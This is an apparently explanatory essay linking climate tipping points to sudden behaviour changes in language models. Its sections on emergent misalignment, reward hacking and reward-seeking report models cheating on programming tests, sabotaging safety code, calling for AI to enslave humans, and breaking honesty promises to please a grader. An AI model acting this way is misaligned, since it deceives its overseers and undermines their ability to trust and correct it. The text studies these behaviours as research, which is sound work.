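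Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, using models of up to 787 million weights. At more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs, they replaced the loss with a local quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at various learning rates. If the simulation became unstable at a learning rate close to the one actually in use, they counted the model as being at the edge of stability. They first had to correct for directions in which the loss curves slightly downwards, which make the simulation unstable at any learning rate even though real training is stable.

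Many of the models, but not all, spent much of their training at the edge. Small batches could keep a model away from it, and a large enough cut in the learning rate moved a model away from it for the rest of the run. After smaller cuts, models sometimes returned to the edge. When Cai and colleagues set the peak learning rate far too high, at 0.04, the estimated limit was only about a tenth of the rate in use. Training continued but ended with a higher loss.

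Sharpness is a slow variable in training, with a calculable stability limit of 2/η. When sharpness passes this limit, training usually oscillates and corrects itself, so sharpness approaching the limit usually doesn't lead to a lasting change in the model's behaviour.

### Context and the deployed model

A deployed model with fixed weights can drift only through changes in its context (the text it has received and produced so far), memory or tools, or through updates. Updates usually happen all at once. Memory can build up over weeks, though users or developers can delete it. Because an agent writes many of its own notes, its memory is often a slow variable within the system rather than an outside forcing.

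Context can change behaviour sharply. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, whether it would say various statements. Before each question they supplied up to 128 example answers that fitted a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one. They also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Their formula for the probability p of an answer that fits the persona is

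log(p/(1 − p)) = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, b reflects the model's initial tendency, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The persona becomes the more likely answer when the right-hand side passes zero, at

N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, for illustration, that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = ½, with no steering. Then p is 0.25% with no examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds moves the crossover from 36 examples to 16. In the experiments, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 on data left out of the fit, and the correlation for crossover points was almost as high.

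In these experiments, context passes all three tests. The researchers supply it in small steps, the model responds to each new context at once, and removing the examples restores the original probabilities. But the result isn't a regime shift of the kind seen in the ocean. Fixed weights give a single set of probabilities for any given context, so the model has no second stable state to switch to. The log odds rise smoothly throughout. A steep response to input can matter a great deal for safety, but it doesn't by itself involve hysteresis or the loss of a regime.

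### When a model's output becomes its input

The situation changes when a model writes a long answer, because each word it produces joins the context for the next. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, analysed this loop in a single attention head, the part of a transformer that weighs earlier words by their relevance. They represent the prompt, good content and bad content by vectors P, G and B. The head forms a weighted average of the words so far and picks the next word whose vector matches it best. After n good words, the average points in the direction of

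e^(P·G)P + n e^(G·G)G

At first the prompt dominates and favours G. But if G matches B better than it matches itself, which is possible when B is a longer vector, every good word also strengthens the case for a bad one. If the prompt contains no good words, the output tips at

n* = e^((P−G)·G) × P·(G − B)/(G·(B − G))

With P·G = 2, P·B = 1, G·G = 1 and G·B = 1.2, n* is 13.6, so the head produces 14 good words and then a bad one. Johnson and Huo call the good state metastable. The prompt and the training determine n* before the answer begins, and no outside influence has to change during the answer. The number of good words so far acts as a slow variable, rather like the heat beneath the sea ice, except that nothing resets it afterwards. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) adds that bad words then reinforce themselves.

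A real language model has many heads and layers, so the exact formula doesn't carry over. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) tests a modified version on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion weights. The modified formula correctly predicted whether a bad answer would come immediately or after a delay in 19 of 21 cases. But the cases came from only three questions, including whether the Earth is flat, and the test didn't check the exact moment of the shift.

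They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who had come to harm. The share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation strongly predicted an undesirable reply (odds ratio 4.7), while the conversation's length had almost no association with one (odds ratio 1.04, where 1 means no association). Length is therefore a poor candidate for a forcing, and the content of the context matters more. These figures fit a feedback in the model, but they could also partly reflect users who keep returning to the same harmful subject.

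The forum post *From Drift to Snap* reports that 20 of the 21 dialogues in which a model broke its instructions did so sharply, most often around the tenth turn. The post calls this a bifurcation, but a sharp break isn't enough to establish one, because a smooth but steep response to accumulating context could look the same in a single dialogue.

### A definition without thresholds

Börner and Dijkstra's 2026 preprint, *To tip or not to tip*, offers a broader definition of tipping that could include some of these cases. Under it, a system tips when a self-amplifying feedback drives a lasting change out of proportion to its cause. The definition doesn't require a steady state, a bifurcation point or hysteresis, and the forcing can be constant.

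In practice, the quantity of interest must respond roughly in proportion to the forcing before the transition, depart from that response during it, and then settle into a different, roughly proportional response. The new behaviour must last at least as long as the transition did, and researchers must trace the departure to a feedback that acts on the same timescale.

The test begins with a model of what would happen without tipping. The simplest is

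m dx/dt = −(x − x*) + βF(t)

where x is the measured quantity, x* its usual value, F the forcing, β the sensitivity and m a response time. In a CESM experiment, a somewhat more complex version that allows oscillations roughly matched the overturning under medium emissions. Under high emissions, it underestimated the weakening by more than 5 Sv, and the salt feedback explains the difference. With more fresh water in the background, the verdict depended on the comparison model. One that allowed oscillations over several centuries classified all four runs correctly, but one with faster oscillations did not.

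The main advantage for AI is that a sudden change can count even if nobody finds a slow forcing or maps the loss landscape. The reinforcement-learning example would probably qualify, because a behaviour that becomes more common receives more reinforcement. So would Johnson and Huo's attention head, if the bad output lasted long enough. Bigelow's persona experiments would not, because the researchers wrote the examples and the model's answers didn't feed back into them.

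The result of the test can also depend on which quantity is measured. At the edge of stability, the swings in the weights amplify themselves and then persist, so their size might pass the test, while the training loss spikes briefly and then keeps falling. Accuracy is also a difficult measure to use because it stops responding in proportion near its limits of 0% and 100%, whether or not there is any feedback.

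The broader definition also lacks much of what made the ocean account useful. It provides no critical value to stay below, no square-root rule to check in advance and no estimate of how far someone would have to reverse a push. Researchers can confirm a tipping event only after the new behaviour has lasted for a while. Börner and Dijkstra leave open how their definition applies to adaptive systems, and a network that is still learning is arguably one.

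## Sudden changes in language models and how to tell them from gradual ones

Most claims that a language model changed suddenly rest on a graph of some score against training time or model size, where the line stays flat for a while and then climbs steeply. A regime shift can produce such a graph, but so can a process with no threshold, and the two require different precautions. If there is a threshold, a developer can try to stay below it and should expect that undoing the change may be hard. If the change was gradual, there is no threshold to stay below, but a better measurement might have revealed the change much earlier.

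### The marks of a regime shift

A true regime shift, in the ocean or in a network, leaves three marks that an experimenter can look for:

1. **Two stable outcomes under identical conditions.** Train many copies on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random start. The results should fall into two groups and stay there when training continues.
2. **Dependence on history.** Change a setting slowly in one direction and then back. The behaviour should return at a different setting from the one at which it left.
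3. **Return after small disturbances.** Nudge the weights, or train briefly on something else, and then resume the original training. The old behaviour should come back after a small nudge but not after a large one.

These tests apply only while training continues, because a model with frozen weights can't return to an earlier state. The small deep linear networks with weight decay come closest to passing them.

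### Harsh scores and the dispute over emergent abilities

Suppose a grader gives credit for an answer only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability a, independently of the others, it gets a 20-token answer right with probability a²⁰. Steady progress on single tokens then produces very different accuracy curves for answers of different lengths.

| Accuracy per token | 5-token answer right | 20-token answer right | 100-token answer right |
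|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | almost never |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Real errors tend to cluster, so the exact figures will differ, but the curve still bends. Sea ice could similarly exaggerate changes in the ice-age ocean.

Researchers have argued over this effect since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the small models would not have predicted it. In one of its examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then accuracy rose sharply.

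Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) challenged claims of sudden emergence in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens one would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement with model size became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option.

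Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their training loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and the same pattern appeared with continuous scores. So all-or-nothing scoring explains many of the sudden jumps in performance, but probably not all of them.

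Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, found another source of apparent jumps. They trained small transformers repeatedly from different random starts, and on some tasks the runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. Larger models succeeded more often. Someone who trains only one model of each size could therefore see a jump even though the odds of success had changed gradually. This is the best evidence in the dispute for two outcomes under identical conditions, although some of the unsuccessful runs may simply have needed more training, as networks that grok do.

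A score that gives no partial credit can still be the right one to use. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, no matter how gradually the model learned to get the other digits right.

### Compounding growth

A behaviour can also spread abruptly in reinforcement learning because it feeds its own growth. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, it is

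ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is the factor by which one update multiplies an answer's probability. The trait spreads if answers that show it tend to gain probability. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward the trait itself, because the trait may occur together with something that earns reward. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

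If every answer either has the trait or lacks it, and p is the share that have it, the equation becomes

Δp = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for answers with and without the trait. Each update therefore multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by ω₁/ω₀.

If that ratio is 1.01 at every step, a trait that starts in one answer in 10,000 takes about 464 steps to reach 1%, another 241 to reach 10% and another 221 to reach half, or 926 in all. It reaches 90% after 221 more, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 442 steps. Someone who checked 100 answers at step 400 would more likely than not find no example of the trait, even though its odds grow at the same rate throughout and the process has no threshold.

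Plotting the logarithm of the odds gives a simple check. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and a change in the underlying process appears as a bend. A trait is hard to measure while it is still very rare, because this takes either a large number of answers or direct access to the probabilities the model assigns.

Two papers give theoretical reasons to expect this kind of growth in reinforcement learning. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives that, in training on problems with checkable answers, a solution's probability changes in proportion to its current value, apart from random terms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects standard learning rules with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which they approach as their steps become very small. Under that equation, strategies that do better than average become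 more common. Real growth can be more abrupt than in the 1% example. In the reinforcement-learning model of the previous section, the growth rate of the odds rose as the behaviour went from rare to common.

Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer suggested by another person, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure how easily suggestions influenced the model's answers, they swapped one wrong suggestion for another and checked whether the answers changed. Over 100 updates, the sum of the Price estimates closely followed the measured change. This is good evidence that the accounting works for language models, but not that they change gradually rather than suddenly, because the equation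 holds in both cases.

The smooth curve is also only an average over many runs. In the suggestion experiment, each update used 128 answers, so one run produced 12,800. If a trait appeared in one answer in 10,000 and stayed that rare, about 28% of runs would never produce it, and training could not reinforce it directly in those runs. Some runs would then acquire the trait and others would not, even without two stable regimes. Longer training would give the remaining runs time to acquire it.

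Even permanent dependence on the starting point doesn't show that a system has a valley, a state it returns to after a small push. Suppose two behaviours earn equal reward, start at 2% and 1% of answers, and crowd out everything else. Both grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays the same and they end at about 67% and 33%. If a nudge then changed the shares to 60% and 40%, they would stay there, because nothing pulls them back. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores such effects of the starting point, along with what it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics".

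Selection does produce two regimes if a trait helps when it is common and hurts when it is rare. Let the log odds change at the rate

r(p − c)

where r is a positive constant and c is a critical share. With c = 0.3, a trait that starts at 25% dies out, while one that starts at 35% takes over, under exactly the same rules. Small disturbances at either end fade away. A fixed grader gives little reason to expect this, since it scores an answer the same way however common that answer is. It is more plausible when a model grades itself, or when several models have to coordinate with one another.

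### Two jumps from 2022

Some changes within a single training run are clearly abrupt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how transformers learn to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In models with at least two layers, these heads formed during a short period early in training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context, and their training loss showed a visible bump.

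A harsh scoring metric can't explain this jump, because the loss is continuous. But the models with enough layers all went through the change and formed induction heads, which suggests a single final outcome. One possible reason for the abruptness is that an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Each is of little use without the other, so both may improve slowly until they start to work together, which would be a form of compounding growth.

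Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reported sharp changes in behaviour between separately trained agents. They gave agents rewards that only roughly matched what the designers wanted, then made the agents more capable, for example by enlarging their networks. In a traffic simulation that rewarded the average speed of the cars, agents above a certain network size kept other cars from merging onto the highway, which raised the average speed but made journeys longer. Because the change occurred between separately trained agents, it passes none of the three tests. It does show that larger agents may behave badly even when smaller ones behaved well.

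### Emergent misalignment

The best-known sudden change in a language model's character comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security.

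Other harmful data can do the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Honesty on MASK, a separate test, fell much less, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The apparent size of the change therefore depends a good deal on the test.

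Measurements taken only before and after fine-tuning can't distinguish a jump from a gradual rise. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tracked a model during fine-tuning. They changed the model only through a very small set of added weights, which made its training easy to follow. The direction of those weights turned abruptly within a short stretch of training. When the researchers amplified the weights, misaligned behaviour rose sharply at around the same point. This is the strongest evidence for a jump in emergent misalignment, though amplification can make the rise look steeper than it is in the unamplified model.

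A model that learns the bad task but stays well behaved elsewhere might be a second stable outcome. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) produced such a model in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, but they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside the task. The generally misaligned solution reached a lower loss and held up better when the weights were disturbed. Both solutions exist, but the experiments reached them under different conditions. The narrow solution would count as a second stable regime only if it stayed narrow after the penalty was removed.

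In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) kept one narrow fine-tuning task fixed and varied the learning schedule to try to reach a different minimum of the loss. No run had clearly better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is evidence against there being two stable outcomes, although they searched only one kind of fine-tuning and could have missed a minimum that is hard to reach.

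If there are two regimes, they would have to be two different sets of weights to which training returns. A model with fixed weights therefore isn't switching between regimes, even if it gives misaligned answers 20% of the time.

Emergent misalignment is a surprisingly broad response to narrow fine-tuning, and there is some evidence that it develops abruptly during training. Researchers have not shown that it is a regime shift. Whether it depends on the model's history is partly a question of how easily it can be reversed, which varies with the repair method.

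### Misalignment that follows learned cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let a model find bad behaviour through reward, whereas in other work on emergent misalignment the researchers choose the bad examples. They first taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early with a success signal. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where such cheats were possible.

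The model learned to cheat, and its scores on a range of misalignment tests rose sharply at about the same time as its rate of cheating. Nobody had trained it to do the things those tests measured. When asked to work on code for a safety project, the final model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

The curves show a jump, but compounding growth is a strong alternative to a sudden change as the explanation. A cheat that passes the tests earns a high reward, so it spreads faster as the model tries it more often. The other misaligned behaviour could then spread along with the cheating. However, the hitchhiking equation describes behaviour in the answers that training reinforces, and the misalignment tests used quite different situations, so the spread to those situations needs a further explanation, such as a change in how the model represents its own character.

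The timing is good evidence that learning to cheat and becoming misaligned were connected, but weak evidence for a threshold, because two curves that rise together can both be gradual on a log-odds scale. To test for two regimes, someone would have to train many copies of the model on the same tasks until all of them discover the cheats, then check whether some stayed well behaved.

### Siding with the grader

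A subtler change can happen while a model's answers still look right. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers behaves identically to one that follows the grader. To tell such models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made copies of a model and taught them opposite beliefs. One copy read thousands of invented documents stating that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy read documents with these preferences reversed. The difference between the copies' code shows whose preference the model follows.

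They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three choices of style, the tendency to side with the grader generally rose during the run, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference changed comparatively little.

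The results were more striking in a variant about honesty, where the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In log odds it grew from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the increase isn't an artefact of using percentages. With only two versions to compare, however, we can't tell whether the gap grew suddenly or gradually.

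The coding results appear to rise gradually, and Højmark and colleagues describe them as a trend. But on the tests designed to reveal this tendency, the early and late versions from the same run both reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts. A model can evidently become more responsive to its grader without mentioning it more often, so someone who only read its reasoning could have missed the change.

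Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points before such training and 86 after it. This fits Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat also changes a model's other behaviour. The shift was again measured only before and after training, so the figures don't show whether it grew suddenly or gradually.

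The rise in o3 may not be typical. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning of this kind doesn't always make a model side with its grader. Whether it does may depend on the details of the tasks or the amount of training.

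*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a way to study such differences. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the growth or decline of a trait into the training pressures behind it.

The variety of the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and the compounding model shows how that could happen. Suppose 900 updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, and each relevant update raises a trait's odds by 1%. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets 90 useful updates, which multiply its odds by about 2.4. A habit of working out what the grader wants helps on all ten, so all 900 updates strengthen it and its odds grow by a factor of about 7,700. The general habit can therefore start out far rarer than the tricks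 and still overtake them.

The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* rests on a toy model. In it, the less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more diverse its training must be for that reasoning to dominate by the end. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. These runs have different settings, so the boundary doesn't show that a single run has two stable regimes. An explanation of why a trait spreads also doesn't imply that it spreads suddenly, since the same pressure can act throughout training.

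Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes weights steadily even when abilities improve a great deal. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the main direction of weight change evolved almost linearly in eight language models, which let them predict later versions from early ones. If the log odds of a behaviour rise in proportion to this movement, its frequency will follow the same S-shaped curve as in compounding growth. A smooth change in the weights can therefore produce a steep change in what users see.

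### Different personas from one starting model

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) comes closer to the first mark of a regime shift than the other work on language models after pretraining. Zhong trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B for 600 steps on prompts that were mostly about the model itself, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Zhong tested two ways of asking for the reward, with 30 runs each, and started every run from the same model with the same prompts in the same order.

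Before training, the model always denied having feelings. After training, some versions claimed to have humanlike feelings, one kind of persona expressed love for the universe, and others produced strings of hyphenated words or praised their own answers as complete and well structured. But many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so their claims about feelings don't necessarily reflect a settled persona.

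Self-grading could supply the feedback that a fixed grader lacks. If a model rates answers more highly for resembling what it already tends to say, common behaviours have an advantage over rare ones, and small random differences early in training can decide which behaviour becomes dominant. But 60 different results could also come from drift among many equally rewarded ways of answering, none of them stable. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project and did not vary most of its design choices. Nudging a few of the finished models and continuing their training would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model in a stable regime should return to its own persona, while a drifting one should move to another.

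## Warning signs before a shift in the ocean

As the overturning circulation approaches a threshold, its tendency to return to its current state weakens, so it should recover more slowly from small disturbances. This effect, called critical slowing down, is the best-known basis for an early-warning signal. It follows directly from Stommel's equation, but researchers have found it hard to detect in the ice-age record.

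### Slower recovery in the two-box ocean

For northward flow, the salinity contrast y obeys dy/dt = f − (1 − y)y, where f is the freshwater input. Let y* be the contrast in the strong regime and u a small departure from it. Putting y = y* + u into the equation gives

du/dt = −(1 − 2y*)u + u²

While u is small, the last term is negligible and the disturbance shrinks exponentially at the rate κ = 1 − 2y*. Since y* = (1 − √(1 − 4f))/2 in the strong regime,

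κ = √(1 − 4f)

The recovery rate falls from 0.6 at f = 0.16 to 0.2 at f = 0.24, and reaches zero at the threshold. This rate also equals the gap between the strong state and the hilltop, so a circulation that recovers slowly needs a smaller push to collapse.

Nobody can nudge the Atlantic and time its recovery, but the weather disturbs it constantly. Suppose these disturbances are random and have strength σ. They increase the average of u² by σ² per unit of time, while recovery reduces it at 2κ times its current value. The two effects balance when

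variance of u = σ²/(2κ)

Slow recovery also makes the state at any moment more like the state shortly before it. The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between values of u separated by a time t, is e^(−κt).

| Freshwater input f | Recovery rate κ | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance (1 at f = 0) | Autocorrelation after one time unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.16 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
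| 0.24 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.2475 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 | 0.90 |

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) point out in *Tipping points* that variance and autocorrelation must both rise as a threshold approaches. If the weather only gets rougher, the noise strength σ and the variance increase, but the autocorrelation stays the same. A rise in only one of the two signals therefore isn't good evidence of an approaching threshold.

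A noise-induced shift need not produce either signal. If f stays constant, so does κ, and the fluctuations before the shift look like those at any other time until an unusual run of disturbances carries the system over the hilltop. Ditlevsen and Johnsen simulated both cases with the equation for a ball in a landscape. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the jump when they moved the forcing steadily towards its threshold over 900 time units, but not when they held the forcing fixed and waited for noise to cause a jump.

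Detecting the signals takes a lot of data. In the linear approximation, the relative error of a variance measured over a long window of length L is about √(2/(κL)). With L = 100, that is 18% at κ = 0.6 and 32% at κ = 0.2. The estimate becomes less reliable as recovery slows and κ falls, because successive values share more information. A longer window reduces the error but makes changes within the window harder to see.

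### Searching the ice-age record

Ditlevsen and Johnsen applied the same calculations to 17 abrupt warmings in NGRIP, an ice core from northern Greenland. They found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of them, and concluded that noise had caused the warmings. The irregular intervals between the warmings fit this conclusion because they resemble those of a process without memory. But the missing signal is weak evidence against a threshold, because Ditlevsen and Johnsen also found that a rise in autocorrelation is difficult to detect with confidence.

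Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, used two measures of memory to study the end of the ice age. Sediment from the Cariaco Basin in the tropical Atlantic provided 2,111 data points from the 900 years before the end of the Younger Dryas, and both measures rose for most choices of window and filter. A Greenland core provided only 132 points before an earlier warming, and its autocorrelation rose or fell depending on those choices.

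Averaging over many events can also strengthen a faint signal. A 2013 analysis that did this found a weak but significant rise in the signal. But in *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials*, Martin Rypdal showed that including the rapid cooling at the start of each cold phase can create a false rise. When he excluded that cooling, the standard signals were no longer significant.

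Rypdal then suggested that slow temperature variations were obscuring a real signal. Greenland's temperature reflects many processes, and perhaps only those that act over decades were losing stability. After he removed variations slower than about a century, the remaining fluctuations grew, on average, as a warming approached, with a p-value of 0.04 (the probability of a rise at least this steep by chance). Including the end of the Younger Dryas lowered the p-value to 0.005. A related test on individual events gave p-values below 0.0001 for three of the 18 transitions he studied. Rypdal still considered the events partly random, since the signal was absent or weak before many of them.

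Niklas Boers (2018) found stronger evidence of warning signs in a more finely sampled version of the same core, but that result depended heavily on the statistical test. Hummel, Boers and Rypdal (2025), in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores*, repeated the analysis with the original method and found that variance rose significantly before 11 of the 17 transitions, autocorrelation before seven, and both before five. They then changed the significance test, which estimates how often a similar trend would arise by chance. The original test scrambled the curves of variance and autocorrelation, while the new one scrambled the temperature record of each cold phase and recalculated the curves. This change alone reduced the counts to four, two and one.

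After some smaller changes, variance rose significantly before five of the 17 transitions, and autocorrelation before two. If each transition has a 5% chance of a false signal, the probability that four or more of the 17 would show one is less than 1%. Chance could easily explain the two rises in autocorrelation, but not the five in variance.

Hummel and colleagues also compared six records from four drilling sites. No warning signal rose significantly before the same transition in all six. The GRIP and GISP2 cores come from sites only about 28 km apart, yet autocorrelation rose significantly before four transitions in GISP2 and before none in GRIP. The two sites had almost the same climate, so much of the difference probably comes from local snow conditions, gaps in the data or laboratory processing. The finely sampled cores show fairly consistent rises in variability before three of the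 warmings, but Hummel and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither confirms nor rules out a threshold.

All of these tests concern warmings, but a future collapse of the circulation would be more like the coolings that ended each warm phase. Hummel and colleagues note that Mitsui and Boers found robust signs of slowing before those coolings, in temperature and dust records from three cores.

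### Volcanic eruptions as a direct test

Variance and autocorrelation are indirect evidence of slowing recovery, because they also depend on the noise. *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events* (Lohmann, 2025) used volcanic eruptions to measure recovery itself. A large eruption cools the climate for a few years, and then the climate returns to its earlier state. Single eruptions differ too much to compare, but the average push from many eruptions should be fairly constant.

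Lohmann used 746 eruptions from between 60,000 and 11,700 years ago, 526 in cold phases and 220 in warm ones. Each left at least about half as much sulphur in the ice as the 1815 eruption of Tambora. He divided every phase into three equal parts and averaged the response to the eruptions in each part over 22 Dansgaard-Oeschger cycles. He measured the response in eight records from the NGRIP ice core, including oxygen isotopes, the thickness of the annual layers, dust and sea salt. The average sulphur spike was about the same size in each part, which suggests that the eruptions' forcing on the climate did not change over the course of a phase.

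In cold phases, the response to eruptions stayed the same in all eight records as the next warming approached, so there was no sign of slowing down. In warm phases, the response in three records (oxygen isotopes, dust and sodium) was stronger in the final third and lasted about two years longer. That final third contained only 74 eruptions, and Lohmann cautions that the averages are too noisy to measure recovery time reliably.

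He also calculated the standard signals. Variance rose in nearly all the records before both kinds of transition. Some of the rise before warmings may be artificial, because the annual layers usually got thicker during a cold phase and thicker layers preserve more of the rapid variation. This could raise the variance by up to 8%. In warm phases the layers thinned by about a third, which should have reduced the variance by up to 22%, so the rise before coolings is harder to dismiss. But the indirect and direct tests often disagreed about individual records. The dust record showed slower recovery before coolings without a rise in variance, and several other records showed the reverse.

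The evidence that recovery slowed is stronger before coolings than before warmings. If the ice-age climate oscillated by itself, with stored heat gradually destabilising the cold regime until it disappeared, recovery should have slowed before warmings too. The results fit an excitable system better, because only its warm regime gradually loses stability. Lohmann also mentions evidence that eruptions triggered some of the warmings, possibly before the cold regime was unstable enough for slowing to show. But he doesn't treat the missing signal as proof that noise alone caused the warmings, because other work suggests that some were predictable well in advance.

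### Identical forcing, different outcomes

The standard warning signals can fail even in a model where every value is known, without the imperfections of an ice-core record. In *Probabilistic anticipation of AMOC transitions under critical forcing magnitudes and rates*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a three-box version of the five-box ocean model. They ran it 20,000 times for each of many freshwater scenarios, with only the noise differing between runs of the same scenario.

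The circulation collapsed when a slowly rising freshwater input passed 0.53 Sv without noise, or 0.43 Sv on average with noise. When the input rose to 0.39 Sv in only 200 years, some runs collapsed and others did not. The model therefore has a probability of collapse rather than a fixed safe limit, and that probability depends on both the amount of fresh water and how fast it arrives.

Zhang and colleagues also studied a rise to 0.42 Sv over 800 years, comparing 50,000 runs that collapsed with 50,000 that didn't. Neither variance nor autocorrelation distinguished the two groups 200 or even 150 years before collapse. One likely reason is that the forcing flattened the valley in the same way in every run. A signal that measures the valley's shape can show that all the runs are at greater risk, but not which ones will collapse by chance.

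They also trained a neural network to estimate the probability that a run would collapse from 200 years of data on the circulation's strength. About 100 years before collapse, its typical estimate for runs that would collapse was higher than almost any estimate for runs that would not. The network also worked in many scenarios that were not in its training data, though less well when the fresh water arrived quickly. Training on examples from all the scenarios improved those results.

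This is an advance over the standard signals, but the test was easier than forecasting the actual Atlantic would be. Zhang and colleagues prepared each run by subtracting the average of the runs that did not collapse, which cannot be done for the real ocean because there is only one run of it. They also dated a collapse from the moment the flow reached zero, so some runs may already have passed the point of no return when the warning came.

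The equal numbers of collapsing and surviving runs also make alarms look more reliable than they would be if collapses were rare. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of collapses and raise a false alarm in 10% of the other runs. If only 50 of 1,000 runs collapse, it gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are wrong.

### Measuring in the wrong direction

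In the two-box model with fixed temperatures, the salinity contrast is the only variable, so any slowing must appear in it. An ocean has many variables, and most may show no slowing. Lohmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *The role of edge states for early-warning of tipping points*, explain which variables should show it. An edge state is an unstable state on the boundary between two regimes. In the landscape picture, it is the lowest pass between two valleys. As a threshold approaches, the valley flattens mainly in the direction of the pass, so the fluctuations grow mainly in that direction. A variable that hardly changes in that direction will not show this growth.

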